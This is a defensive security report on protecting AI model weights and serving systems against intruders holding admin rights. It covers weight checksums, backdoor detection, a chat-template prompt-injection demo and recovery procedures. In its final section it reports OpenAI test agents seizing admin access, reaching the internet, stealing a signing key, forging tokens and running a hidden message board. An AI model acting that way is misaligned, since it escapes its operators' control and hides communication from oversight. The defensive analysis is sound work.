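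RADAR divides the weights into groups and adds up each group to get a sum *M*. It rounds *M*/128 and *M*/256 down to whole numbers and stores only one bit for each, recording whether it is odd or even. If *M* is 1,000, then *M*/128 rounds down to 7, which is odd. If a flipped bit in a weight raises the sum by 128 to 1,128, *M*/128 rounds down to 8, which is even, so RADAR detects a mismatch with the stored bit.

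An attacker could hide a flipped bit from a group's checksum by flipping a second bit in the same group in the other direction. To make that difficult, RADAR uses a secret key to decide which weights to subtract instead of add, and it builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory. When a check fails, RADAR sets the whole group to zero, which repairs much of the damage because most weights are already close to zero. After ten flips had cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, RADAR restored it to between 61% and 66%, depending on group size. This repair is a temporary measure to keep the service running while the operator fetches a clean copy of the model.

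*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) reduces the work of checking by identifying the layers where bit flips do the most damage and hashing only those. This gives a provable bound on detection, but an attacker can still look for a less efficient attack in the unchecked layers.

Newer schemes embed the check in the weights, which avoids fetching separate codes from memory. *SANAI* (2026) does this with parity bits that depend on a secret key. One configuration caught every flip of the second-highest bit and half the flips of the next one down. But it detected few flips of the highest bit, and one of the alternatives tested raised that rate only to about 21%. This is a serious weakness if attackers prefer the highest bit as strongly as they did in RADAR's tests.

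*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies cryptographic checks to language models. It adjusts the lowest bits of the weights so that each small unit carries a 36-bit check that only the holder of a key can compute. The accelerator can start computing once the first checks pass, but no result leaves the chip until a longer check confirms the whole segment. Adjusting the weights makes the model less than 0.4% worse at predicting text on the usual measure. SILK also protects the KV cache.

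| Method | What it detects | Added time | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and hashing everything | Any change present during the read | 200 seconds per terabyte | Honest access to memory |
| RADAR | About 96% of the chosen flips in an image classifier | Under 1% of inference time, in simulation | Secure memory on the chip and an honest operating system |
| SILK | All but a calculated 2^−122 of forgeries | 0.41% when reading the weights of a small language model, in simulation | New circuits in the accelerator |

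SILK is far stronger than RADAR, and it adds less time than the 1.95% that Qi and colleagues measured for separate codes. But operators can't install SILK on the accelerators they own. For now, their practical options are error-correcting memory, occasional hashing and tests of the model's behavior.

### Testing the model by its answers

A behavioural check sends the model fixed test prompts and compares its answers with recorded ones. It needs no access to memory, and it tests everything between the prompt and the answer, including the serving software and the filters. It is very good at finding severe damage. A healthy ResNet50 would classify about 16 of 20 test images correctly, and the one GPUHammer damaged would almost certainly get none right.

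Subtle changes are harder to find because a language model's answers vary even when the operator turns off random sampling. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With numbers rounded to three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. An inference server may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling. These tiny differences can change which word the model picks when two possible next words are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

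An output fingerprint avoids some of this noise. The operator records the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words after each test prompt, rather than the finished text. These probabilities shift only slightly between healthy runs. The operator measures this normal variation on healthy replicas and raises an alarm if later probabilities differ from the recorded ones by more than that. New chips or serving software can change the normal values, so the operator must record the fingerprint again after an upgrade.

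Suppose the operator compares a model's finished answers to 200 prompts with recorded answers, and 2% of a healthy model's answers differ. A healthy run then averages four mismatches. If the alarm requires at least 11, a healthy replica will trigger it about once in 400 runs, so 100 replicas tested every hour would produce about six false alarms a day. A change that affected one answer in ten would cause about 24 mismatches and almost always trigger the alarm. The test would miss a backdoor that affects none of the 200 answers.

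An intruder who controls the serving software can recognise the test prompts and send them to a clean copy of the model. Operators can make this harder by changing the prompts often and sending them through the gateway as ordinary user requests.

Defenders cannot feasibly test every possible backdoor trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 4,000 years.

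### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A better search method doesn't always help either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for some cases in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They describe two ways a dishonest supplier entrusted with training a classifier could plant a backdoor in it.

The first works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The supplier adds a hidden test to the model that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the answer the supplier wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Only the supplier has the private key, so a customer who can only send inputs and look at the answers would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. The proof therefore assumes that signatures can't be forged without the key, as most internet security does. The proof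 doesn't cover a customer who opens the model and finds the hidden test.

In the second construction, the backdoor stays hidden even from a customer who has the weights and all the training data. The supplier uses the prescribed training method and data, and replaces only the random numbers used in training. The replacements look random but have a hidden structure that the supplier can exploit. Detecting that structure would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof applies only to a family of methods that learn from randomly chosen features of the data, and modern language models don't use these methods.

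The result rules out a detector that works on every model. It doesn't show that the backdoors real intruders plant are undetectable, since most attackers won't use such a construction. It also doesn't weaken hashing. If an intruder swaps a clean model for one with an undetectable backdoor, the hash changes, so the operator can reject the file without finding the backdoor. Detection matters when the operator has no clean copy to compare with, because the model came from someone else or the intruder was present during training.

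The largest attempt to build detectors for that situation was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2019. Its final report, which Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote with the research teams, describes two main approaches:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.
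- Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

Both can raise false alarms because models acquire weaknesses without any attacker. A classifier that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An outsider can exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a planted trigger, and Reese and colleagues found that these "natural" trojans make it hard to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. A positive result is therefore a reason to look at how the team trained the model, but it doesn't prove that someone tampered with it.

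In the programme, detectors that worked on images often failed on text. Its report calls traditional methods obsolete for today's largest language models, whose triggers can be abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. Removing a known backdoor without harming the model is also an unsolved problem, so an operator who finds one should restore weights from before the intrusion rather than try to repair the current ones.

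### The small files that steer the model

An intruder can also change a model's behaviour through its system prompt, chat template, filter settings or adapters. The chat template turns the separate messages of a conversation into the single stream of text that the model reads. The filter settings determine how suspicious a request must be before the system blocks it. If scores go no higher than 1 and a filter blocks requests that score above 0.5, an intruder can switch it off by deleting two characters, which changes the threshold to 5.

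An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customises a model for some purpose. In the common method known as LoRA, the server adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to a large one:

W′ = W + BA

If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With a typical width of 16, *B* and *A* together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many, but their product can change every weight in *W*. An operator who hashes only the base model will not detect a malicious adapter. *BadEngram* describes a similar problem. Its attack changed the weights that connect a memory component to the rest of the model but not the memory table itself, so a check of the table would not have detected it.

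In *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (August 2026), Itach and Luz of Oasis Security described an attack on chat templates. They had found a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's tool for running the AI agent OpenClaw in a sandbox. NemoClaw could run the agent's model on the user's own computer through a program called Ollama, but it left the Ollama server open to outside requests. If the user visited a malicious web page, the page could take control of the server without a password.

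In a demonstration, they used this access to add a hidden instruction to the chat template. The server then attached the instruction to every system prompt the agent sent, so starting a new conversation or rewriting the system prompt didn't help. The model's name, size and description looked the same, and a hash of the weights would have matched, because the attack changed only the template. The sandbox gave little protection, because the attacker could now direct the agent, which could still use all the tools and accounts its owner had given it.

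NVIDIA released a fix on 25 August. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), the flaw is numbered CVE-2026-65105, has a severity of 8.1 out of 10, and affects Linux versions of NemoClaw up to 0.0.25. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) urged users to update. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) quotes advice from Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck for anyone still using the older arrangement. He says the model server should accept connections only from its own machine, with a proxy in front that requires a login and accepts only approved host names.

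NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports no known real attacks at the time Oasis disclosed the flaw. It also claims that a poisoned template survives restarts and reloads of the model, which is true as long as the altered definition stays on the disk. The owner can remove it by restoring the original template or reinstalling the model from a trusted source. Updating NemoClaw blocks this route of attack but wouldn't by itself undo a change an attacker had already made, so owners of exposed machines should also check their templates.

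Protecting small files takes much less computing time than protecting weights, since a computer can hash all of them in well under a second. The signed manifest should cover the system prompt, chat template, adapters and filter settings along with the weights, and the server should not start if any of them differs from the manifest. An administrator can often change these settings while the server is running, as the NemoClaw attack did, so the operator also has to compare the values in use with the manifest every few minutes.

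Operators can also test a template by running a sample conversation through it and comparing the hash of the output with a recorded one. The hashes should match exactly, because filling in a template is ordinary text processing with no rounding errors. An instruction added to every system prompt would change the hash. But templates can contain conditions, and one that adds an instruction only when a certain word appears would pass if the sample didn't contain that word, so operators still need to hash the template itself.

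## What can still be contained or verified when the attacker has administrator access?

An administrator who can edit a chat template can also edit the program that checks the template's hash. Most of the defences described so far share this weakness, because someone with administrator rights installed them and an intruder with the same rights can remove them. Some can still work, depending on which machine or account the intruder controls.

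### Why a clean report can be worthless

Suppose a program on a server looks for changes and sends "nothing found" to a dashboard every minute. An intruder who takes over the operating system can stop the program and send the message in its place. Signing the message doesn't help if the key is in the server's memory, where the intruder can read it. The dashboard then receives the same message whether or not the server is compromised.

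A short formula shows how much a clean report is worth, if healthy servers always send one:

probability of compromise after a clean report = cq / (cq + 1 − c)

Here *c* is the probability of compromise before seeing the report, and *q* is the chance that a compromised server still sends a clean report. If *c* is 20% and the intruder forges every report, *q* is 1 and a clean report leaves the probability of compromise at 20%. If the intruder can fool the check only one time in ten, a clean report lowers the probability to 2.4%.

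This argument applies only to clean reports. An alarm from a compromised monitor still deserves attention, since an intruder has little reason to raise one. A monitor that suddenly stops reporting deserves attention too. Records that reached another machine before the takeover are still good evidence. Many intruders never tamper with the monitor, so it is still worth running.

The programmer Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed how far the problem extends. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described tampering with a compiler, the program that turns source code written by people into code a machine can run:

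1. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that he knew.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen this, so he added another change. Whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both changes.
3. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted the changes from the source code.

From then on, clean source code produced a tampered compiler, which produced a tampered login program. Reading the source of either program would not reveal the tampering. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and that tampering becomes harder to detect at lower levels of the machine.

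The tampering was still detectable. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes and therefore a weak source, relays that a colleague noticed the compiler's file growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. A note in an annotated copy of Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* cites a countermeasure that David A. Wheeler developed in his doctoral dissertation. A defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and compilation is repeatable, the final file is identical to the suspect compiler's own file. To pass the test, an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers in matching ways.

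A check counts as evidence only if it depends on something the intruder doesn't control. Coffee (2004) drew a similar lesson in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*. He thought people should treat important computer systems as untrustworthy and surround them with independent technical and procedural limits.

A hardware root of trust such as a TPM signs its registers with a key that the operating system can't read, so an administrator can't forge the signature. But security chips run their own firmware, and anyone who can replace it can falsify what the chip reports. An outside verifier also needs an independent source of evidence. If it reads a file through the suspect operating system, an attacker who controls that system can falsify the contents. A network switch that counts the bytes leaving a server provides stronger evidence, because the data has to pass through it.

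### What fails and what holds at each level

For any control, a defender can list the accounts able to switch it off and check whether the credential graph has a path to any of them from the compromised machine. If it does, the control will last only until the intruder finds that path.

| What the intruder controls | Controls that fail | Controls that can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system of one host | Local sensors, host firewall, container boundaries, logs kept on the host | Switch rules, the hypervisor, services that reject the host's credentials, logs already sent elsewhere |
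| Hypervisor | Virtual firewalls, memory inspection, pausing virtual machines | Physical switches, encryption of confidential virtual machines |
| Firmware or management controller | Reinstalling the operating system, remote shutdown | Physical switches, cutting the power, replacing the hardware |
| Cluster administrator's account | Kubernetes network rules, quarantine labels, rules on which containers may start | Separately managed clusters, cloud permissions, outside key services |
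| Identity system | Every control that accepts its logins, including approvals and revocation | Accounts and hardware keys registered elsewhere, physical disconnection |

Defenders can still contain a single host by pausing the whole machine through the hypervisor, disabling its port at the switch and making other services reject its credentials. None of these steps depends on the host carrying out a command.

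An intruder who controls the hypervisor can resume a paused virtual machine and bypass any virtual firewall the hypervisor runs. A confidential virtual machine is supposed to keep its contents secret even then, but the intruder can still stop it or prevent it from starting. Trusted hardware therefore does not guarantee that the service stays available.

Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server or replace its firmware remotely. It keeps running while the main processor is off. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists it as one route by which an attacker can rewrite a server's firmware without physical access. An intruder who controls it may be able to restart a server that the defender shut down remotely, so someone has to pull the power cable to make sure the server stays off.

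An attacker with administrator access to a cluster can lift a quarantine with one command and take over every node, so the defender has to contain the whole cluster from outside. This fails if other clusters accept the same credential, as they did with Hugging Face's over-privileged connector.

The identity system is the worst system to lose, because defenders normally log in through it to revoke accounts, change switch settings and read the logs. An intruder who controls it can create new administrator accounts as fast as the team removes them, or lock the team out. The operator therefore needs a few emergency accounts that the identity system didn't issue and can't cancel, with their keys on hardware tokens in a safe.

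### Trusted hardware against the host's own administrator

Trusted execution environments are meant to protect virtual machines and GPUs even from someone with root or hypervisor access, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*. If they work, an operator could lose control of the whole host and still keep the model's weights secret. Several disclosures in 2026 weakened that promise for AMD's version, SEV-SNP, through attacks that don't require opening a server.

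In May, AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw that could let a local administrator run code in the secure processor, the part of the chip that manages protected memory and signs attestation reports. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, dated 9 June (Thomas-Krenn, *AMD Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026), describes a flaw in fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC server chips. A malicious hypervisor could change how the secure processor reads memory, making it use old data and lose changes that a protected machine had just made. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes another way an administrator could compromise the integrity of protected machines on some newer chips.

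AMD has released or planned updates for the secure-processor and routing flaws. An operator can install an update and have the verifier reject older firmware, but this works only if a machine can't report a false firmware version.

AMD designed SEV-SNP to use a chain of hashes to prevent old, vulnerable firmware from signing a report as if it were new firmware. Each chip contains a secret root seed, and each firmware component has a version number from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the seed for version *v* is the root seed hashed 255 − *v* times, so version 250 gets a seed hashed 5 times and version 240 gets one hashed 15 times. Anyone with the seed for version 250 can hash it ten more times to get the seed for version 240, but nobody can calculate the version 250 seed from the version 240 seed without reversing the hash. The protection depends on keeping the root seed secret, because anyone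 who has it can calculate the seed for every version.

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from a third-generation EPYC chip, known as Milan, using only software and control of the host. They first returned the chip to old firmware with a known flaw, then exploited a weakness in how the chip protects the seed. With the seed, they could forge valid reports for any firmware version.

AMD and the researchers disagree about how serious this is. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it isn't possible on current firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the second step in April 2026, AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depends on the first step. But the host's administrator, whom SEV-SNP's threat model assumes is hostile, can reinstall the old firmware. The code that starts the secure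 processor is permanently fixed in the chip and doesn't prevent a return to older versions. AMD said that a report would reveal the old version, but an attacker with a stolen root seed can hide it.

Shen and Qin tested one processor model and claim the result only for the Milan generation. They have published their code, so others can check it. Until someone shows that the attack doesn't work, an operator has good reason not to release the keys to model weights to Milan servers based on attestation alone. The repairs Shen and Qin suggest, such as preventing later changes to the permanent memory that holds the seed, would mainly help future chips.

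### The physical attacks of 2025

Between late September and late October 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small device, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. All three exploit limits in how current chips encrypt memory.

| Attack | Access needed | Guarantee broken | Chipmakers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Interposer on DDR4 memory, plus privileged access | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory, on Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP | Outside the threat model. AMD plans no fix, and Intel points to a feature in newer chips |
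| WireTap | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Secrecy of protected memory and attestation keys, on SGX | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail | Interposer on DDR5 memory, plus a compromised kernel | Secrecy of keys on Intel's TDX and SEV-SNP, and reliable attestation, including NVIDIA's for GPUs | Outside the threat model, with no fix planned by AMD |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The Battering RAM device costs about $50, according to The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek reports that its inventors published everything needed to build one and confirmed that software or firmware updates can't fix the problem. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a copy of an Ars Technica article, describes TEE.fail as cheap and simple too, so the cost of equipment no longer offers much protection.

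Intel says its standard memory encryption was not designed to stop physical attackers. It offers only limited secrecy against them and cannot detect altered or replayed memory. An integrity feature in fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 among the platforms that TEE.fail covers, so newer hardware doesn't fully solve the problem.

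AMD declined to act on the physical attacks described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it considered them outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers a different physical attack that AMD also considered outside the threat model, but for that one it released updates on 2 December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. AMD may therefore be able to fix an attack even when it calls the attack "out of scope" and doesn't guarantee protection against it.

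A remote intruder with administrator rights can't plug in an interposer, so locked server rooms still protect the operator's own machines. But an attacker could buy a server and use an interposer on that. According to SecurityWeek, attackers can use TEE.fail to extract attestation keys and then run AI workloads without protection on hardware that appears protected. An intruder who has copied encrypted weights and can reach the service that holds the decryption key might obtain the key by sending a forged attestation report from their own server.

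The service can prevent this by accepting reports only from machines on the operator's inventory. Intel similarly recommends that platform owners use the certificates of the machines they hold to show which ones they control, and so how well they protect them. A customer renting cloud servers has to rely on the provider for this information. The inventory doesn't solve the Milan problem, because there the intruder can steal the seed of a listed machine.

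### Storm-0558 and the forged tokens

An attacker with valid credentials is the hardest case for a defender because the attacker's activity looks like ordinary work. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators believe has ties to China, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, traced the intrusion to one stolen key.

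Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. The group used it to make its own tokens. These should have worked only for consumer mailboxes, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant they also worked for business and government mailboxes. The board says the group could therefore access essentially any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online email service.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was replacing consumer keys by hand at the time, but stopped after a replacement contributed to a major outage that year. The responsible teams received no automatic alert that an old key was still active.

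The US State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that monitored a log of access to mailbox items. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the new alerts could have reflected normal activity, but staff investigated them. Only customers who paid for a more expensive licence could get the log. British victims didn't have the log, which made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to check Microsoft's account of earlier activity.

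Microsoft wrongly assumed for about ten days that the group had stolen passwords or compromised devices, and the British team lost two days collecting victims' devices. On 26 June Microsoft found that someone was signing tokens with the 2016 key. It cancelled the key and cleared stored copies of credentials derived from it. The group almost immediately began sending phishing messages to regain access to the same mailboxes, a good sign that its forged tokens had stopped working.

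Microsoft considered 46 explanations for the theft of the key and had confirmed none by the time the board finished its review. It suspected a link to a 2021 intrusion through an engineer's account, but had no logs showing the key being taken. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It soon realised that it lacked evidence for an important part of that explanation, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024. Meanwhile, customers believed that Microsoft knew how the intruder had got in.

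If the theft did happen in 2021, replacing keys every month would have made the stolen one useless long before May 2023. A separate key for each customer would have limited the damage to one customer. The board recommends both, along with several ways to recognise or block illegitimate tokens. How well they work depends on where the token came from:

| Token | Record of every token issued | Token tied to one session or request | Log of what the account did |
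|---|---|---|---|
| Forged with a stolen signing key | Exposes the forgery | Little help, because the forger can tie it to a session of their own | May show unusual use |
| Genuine, but stolen from a user | No help | Blocks use elsewhere | May show unusual use |
| Genuine, issued by a compromised identity system | No help | No help | May show unusual use |

The record of issued tokens is especially useful because no one has to judge what looks suspicious. If services accepted 1,000,000 different tokens yesterday and the record contains 999,997 of them, the other three were either forged or left out of the record by mistake. Google redesigned its identity system to rely on such records where possible. The board notes that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. It also fails if the intruder can write to the record, so operators should keep the record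 apart from the signing key.

Amazon's cloud has customers sign each request to its main service separately instead of using reusable tokens, so someone who intercepts a signature can only repeat the same action. The board also describes hiding private information in genuine tokens so that a naive forgery stands out. It recommends this only as an early warning, since a careful forger could discover the pattern and copy it.

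Nothing in the table reliably exposes an intruder who controls the identity system, because every token is then genuine and on record. The defender can still look for unusual behaviour, as the State Department did, and rely on controls that require more than a login.

### Controls outside the intruder's reach

A hardware security module is a device that stores a key and makes signatures without releasing it. An intruder who controls a server with permission to use the module can make it sign anything but can't take the key, so forging stops when the defender disconnects that server. The defender must still cancel whatever the module signed in the meantime. If the module keeps its own count of signatures, comparing that count with the identity system's records will also reveal extra ones. Storm-0558 could forge tokens on its own equipment because it had the key. The board accepts that such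 modules may not suit every large system, but says providers should at least isolate their keys.

Model weights can't get quite the same protection. Accelerators have to load them to answer requests, so an intruder who controls the server can usually read them from memory unless a trusted execution environment blocks that access.

Requiring two people to approve an action prevents an intruder with one stolen account from exporting weights or changing the signing key, but only if the system that performs the action enforces the rule. If a web page collects both approvals and then uses an account with full privileges to do the work, an intruder with that account can act without the approvals. Approvers should also confirm the request on a separate device, because a compromised laptop could show them one request while submitting another.

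Suppose 20 administrators can approve a change, and each account has an independent 2% chance of being compromised. The chance that an intruder controls at least one account is 33%, and the chance of controlling at least two is 6%. If only five people can approve, the chance of controlling at least two falls to 0.4%. Reducing the number of approvers helps as much as adding a second approval. The risk is higher if all the accounts depend on the same identity system, since an intruder who compromises that system gets every account.

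A separate administration network carries commands to switches, management controllers and key services. Ordinary servers can't reach it, and administrators use dedicated laptops with accounts that the main identity system doesn't issue. This separate network lets a defender disable a switch port even while the intruder controls the main network. Operators often undo the separation for convenience, for example by letting people log in to the administration network with their normal passwords. The credential graph will show such a connection as an arrow.

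Write-once storage accepts new log entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones before a set date. An intruder can still add false entries or stop the server from sending any. If the server numbers each entry and sends one every minute even when nothing happens, missing entries become noticeable. The storage needs a different administrator from the servers, or the intruder could shut it down. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping records of access to signing keys for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. With such records, Microsoft might have been able to find out what happened in 2021.

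Unplugging network cables is the most dependable form of containment, because an attacker can't use an administrator account to plug them back in. It requires someone on site who knows which cables to pull, since an AI server is usually on several networks. It also stops the service completely, so operators should arrange the cabling beforehand so that they can disconnect only part of the system. For example, they could disconnect the weights store from the internet while servers that have already loaded the model keep running.

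### Limiting how fast data can leave

An outbound limit works even against an intruder with valid credentials and full administrator rights, provided the intruder can't change it. The earlier limit on the model store relied on a network rule, which an administrator with enough privileges could delete. A physically slow connection, or a switch on the separate administration network, is much harder to tamper with.

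The time needed to copy *S* bytes at *r* bits per second is 8*S*/*r*. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes 8,000 seconds at 1 Gbit/s and 800,000 seconds at 10 Mbit/s:

| Limit on all outgoing traffic | 1 TB of weights | Same weights compressed to 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days |

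The last column matters because an intruder can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This makes the model slightly less accurate, but a thief may accept that loss.

An operator can set the limit according to how long it expects to take to notice an intruder. AISI took about three days to discover what its test agents were doing. At 10 Mbit/s, an intruder could take 324 GB in that time, which is about a third of the original weights but more than the whole compressed copy. To keep the loss below a tenth of the compressed copy, the limit would have to be about 0.8 Mbit/s.

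Text needs little capacity. If each user receives 50 five-byte word fragments a second, 10 Mbit/s is enough for 5,000 users at once. Encryption and formatting reduce that number, often greatly if the server sends each fragment as a separate message. The operator can place the gateway on the users' side of the slow connection, so that it adds the formatting after the text has passed through. A busy service would need a higher limit, and a service that produces images or video would need a much higher one.

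Like the earlier limit, this one has to apply to the total data leaving by all routes, including backups, software updates and the management network. Neither limit can protect small secrets such as keys, which need hardware security modules. Model weights still need the outbound limit.

### RAND's security levels and the cost of reaching them

RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each describes the attackers that a system can probably withstand:

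| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

An insider may start with administrator access, so from level 3 onwards an operator needs controls that no single administrator can remove. The interposer attacks matter most at levels 4 and 5, where an attacker might get a technician into a data centre or intercept equipment on its way there. RAND's proposals against the strongest attackers include physical limits on outgoing bandwidth, isolated networks for work with the weights, and special hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights. As the outbound calculation shows, a physical bandwidth limit still slows the theft of weights after an attacker has defeated every software control.

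One objection is the cost of a second network, dedicated laptops, hardware modules and staff on call. Operators may also abandon a control that disrupts the service, as Microsoft did when it stopped replacing keys after doing so led to an outage. The best answer is to automate the control, as the board recommends for key replacement, and to rehearse how to respond when it fails. Operators can also reserve the strictest controls for the weights store, signing keys, identity system and logs, which are a small part of an AI company's computers.

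Researchers may object that the controls slow their work. If 50 researchers each need four approvals a day, and each approval takes ten minutes, the company spends about 33 hours a day approving requests, and approvers would soon stop examining them carefully. But most research doesn't require taking the weights anywhere. If researchers work inside the protected network, where connection speeds needn't be limited, only exports and changes to the core need approval. Ten of those a day would take 100 minutes. This still burdens people who need outside data or want to share a model with a partner, and some projects will take longer.

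Two administrators acting together can defeat a rule that requires two approvals. Choosing approvers from different departments makes this less likely, and a one-day delay before an export gives others time to notice the pending export in logs that neither approver can erase. Requiring more approvers reduces the risk further but slows legitimate changes in an emergency. Operators can avoid much of this slowdown by letting one person cut off access but requiring several to restore it.

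## How is trust restored after the intruder has been removed?

Whoever approves reconnecting a service first needs good reason to think the intruder can't come back. Deleting the intruder's programs isn't enough, because an intruder with administrator rights may also have created accounts, copied keys, changed settings or replaced a file that the next installation will use. None of these requires a malicious program to keep running, so a scan for malicious programs can find nothing while the intruder still has a copied signing key on a computer unknown to the defender.

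Deleting the intruder's changes works only if the team knows all of them. A rebuild needs only one source the team can trust, and it also removes changes nobody has found. That is why Hugging Face rebuilt its core clusters from scratch. But a rebuild doesn't cancel stolen credentials, and it brings back the original weakness unless the team has fixed it.

### The order of recovery

Suppose an intruder has stolen a database password and still controls the operating system of one inference server. When the team issues a new password and sends it to the inference servers, the intruder reads it there. The repair appears to have succeeded because the old password no longer works and alerts about its use stop. Creating a new signing key on a compromised machine is worse, because the intruder can immediately resume forging credentials.

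Each stage of recovery therefore has to rest on one that is already clean:

1. Administrative base. The team sets up a few newly installed computers on a separate network, with accounts that the compromised identity system didn't issue. It does all later work from these.
2. Identity and signing keys. The team rebuilds the identity system, creates new signing keys and makes every service reject the old ones. Restoring the system from a backup made during the intrusion could bring back the intruder's accounts.
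3. Machines. The team restores the firmware, reinstalls each machine from a verified image and gives it new secrets only after it passes attestation.
4. Models and data. The servers load weights, settings and datasets that the team has checked against hashes from before the intrusion.
5. Connections. The team reconnects the system to other clusters, partners and the internet, one link at a time.

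The credential graph helps the team decide what order to rebuild systems in. If control of one system gives control of another, the team should rebuild the controlling system first. Sometimes the graph contains a loop. For example, the control plane may be able to change the build server, while the build server produces the control plane's software. If the team cleans one while the other is still running, the intruder can compromise it again through the other. The team has to take both offline at the same time or build replacements that never connect to the old systems.

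In an emergency, operators have a reason to replace a stolen password before rebuilding the machines that use it. Revoking the password immediately can stop a theft in progress, even if the replacement isn't safe yet. The team should then treat the replacement as temporary and issue another after the rebuild.

### OpenAI's two clean-ups

OpenAI's research systems went through two clean-ups in July 2026, and the first failed within two days. The intruders were the company's own test agents, and OpenAI gave them access to the repaired server again when it restarted the tests. An outsider would have had to break in again, so the agents' quick return doesn't show how fast an ordinary intruder would come back, but the recovery problems apply more generally.

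The server in question supplied software packages to test machines that had no direct internet access. On 26 June agents became administrators of it, and over the following days they installed add-ons that ran their commands. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff linked the activity to a test but advised that the test didn't have to stop. OpenAI gives this sequence for what followed:

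| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July | Responders find the compromise, take the server offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 6 July | A rebuilt server goes online, about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server and set up a new message board |
| 13 July | Agents exploit another flaw, steal the key that signs the server's login tokens and forge an administrator token |
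| 19 July | Other agents find a copy of the key and regain administrator access |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stops the tests and starts a full rebuild |

Replacing every key during the first clean-up on 5 July wouldn't have prevented the return on 19 July, because the agents didn't steal the key until 13 July.

The first clean-up failed because it fixed too little. Responders blocked the method the agents had used to become administrators and removed a login that many test machines shared. But the rebuilt server still had other flaws, and the agents could still reach it. The leaders of the response also hadn't realized that agents were using the server to pass messages to one another.

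On 19 July the problem was an earlier theft that OpenAI hadn't yet connected to the server. The stolen key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens were all in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read without logging in. The agents that found them used a different model from the agents responsible for the earlier activity. They could create a new administrator token at any time, so they didn't need a hidden program to keep their access. Replacing the key after 13 July would have made the stolen copy useless, but the flaw that exposed the key remained open until 20 July, so agents could have stolen the replacement too.

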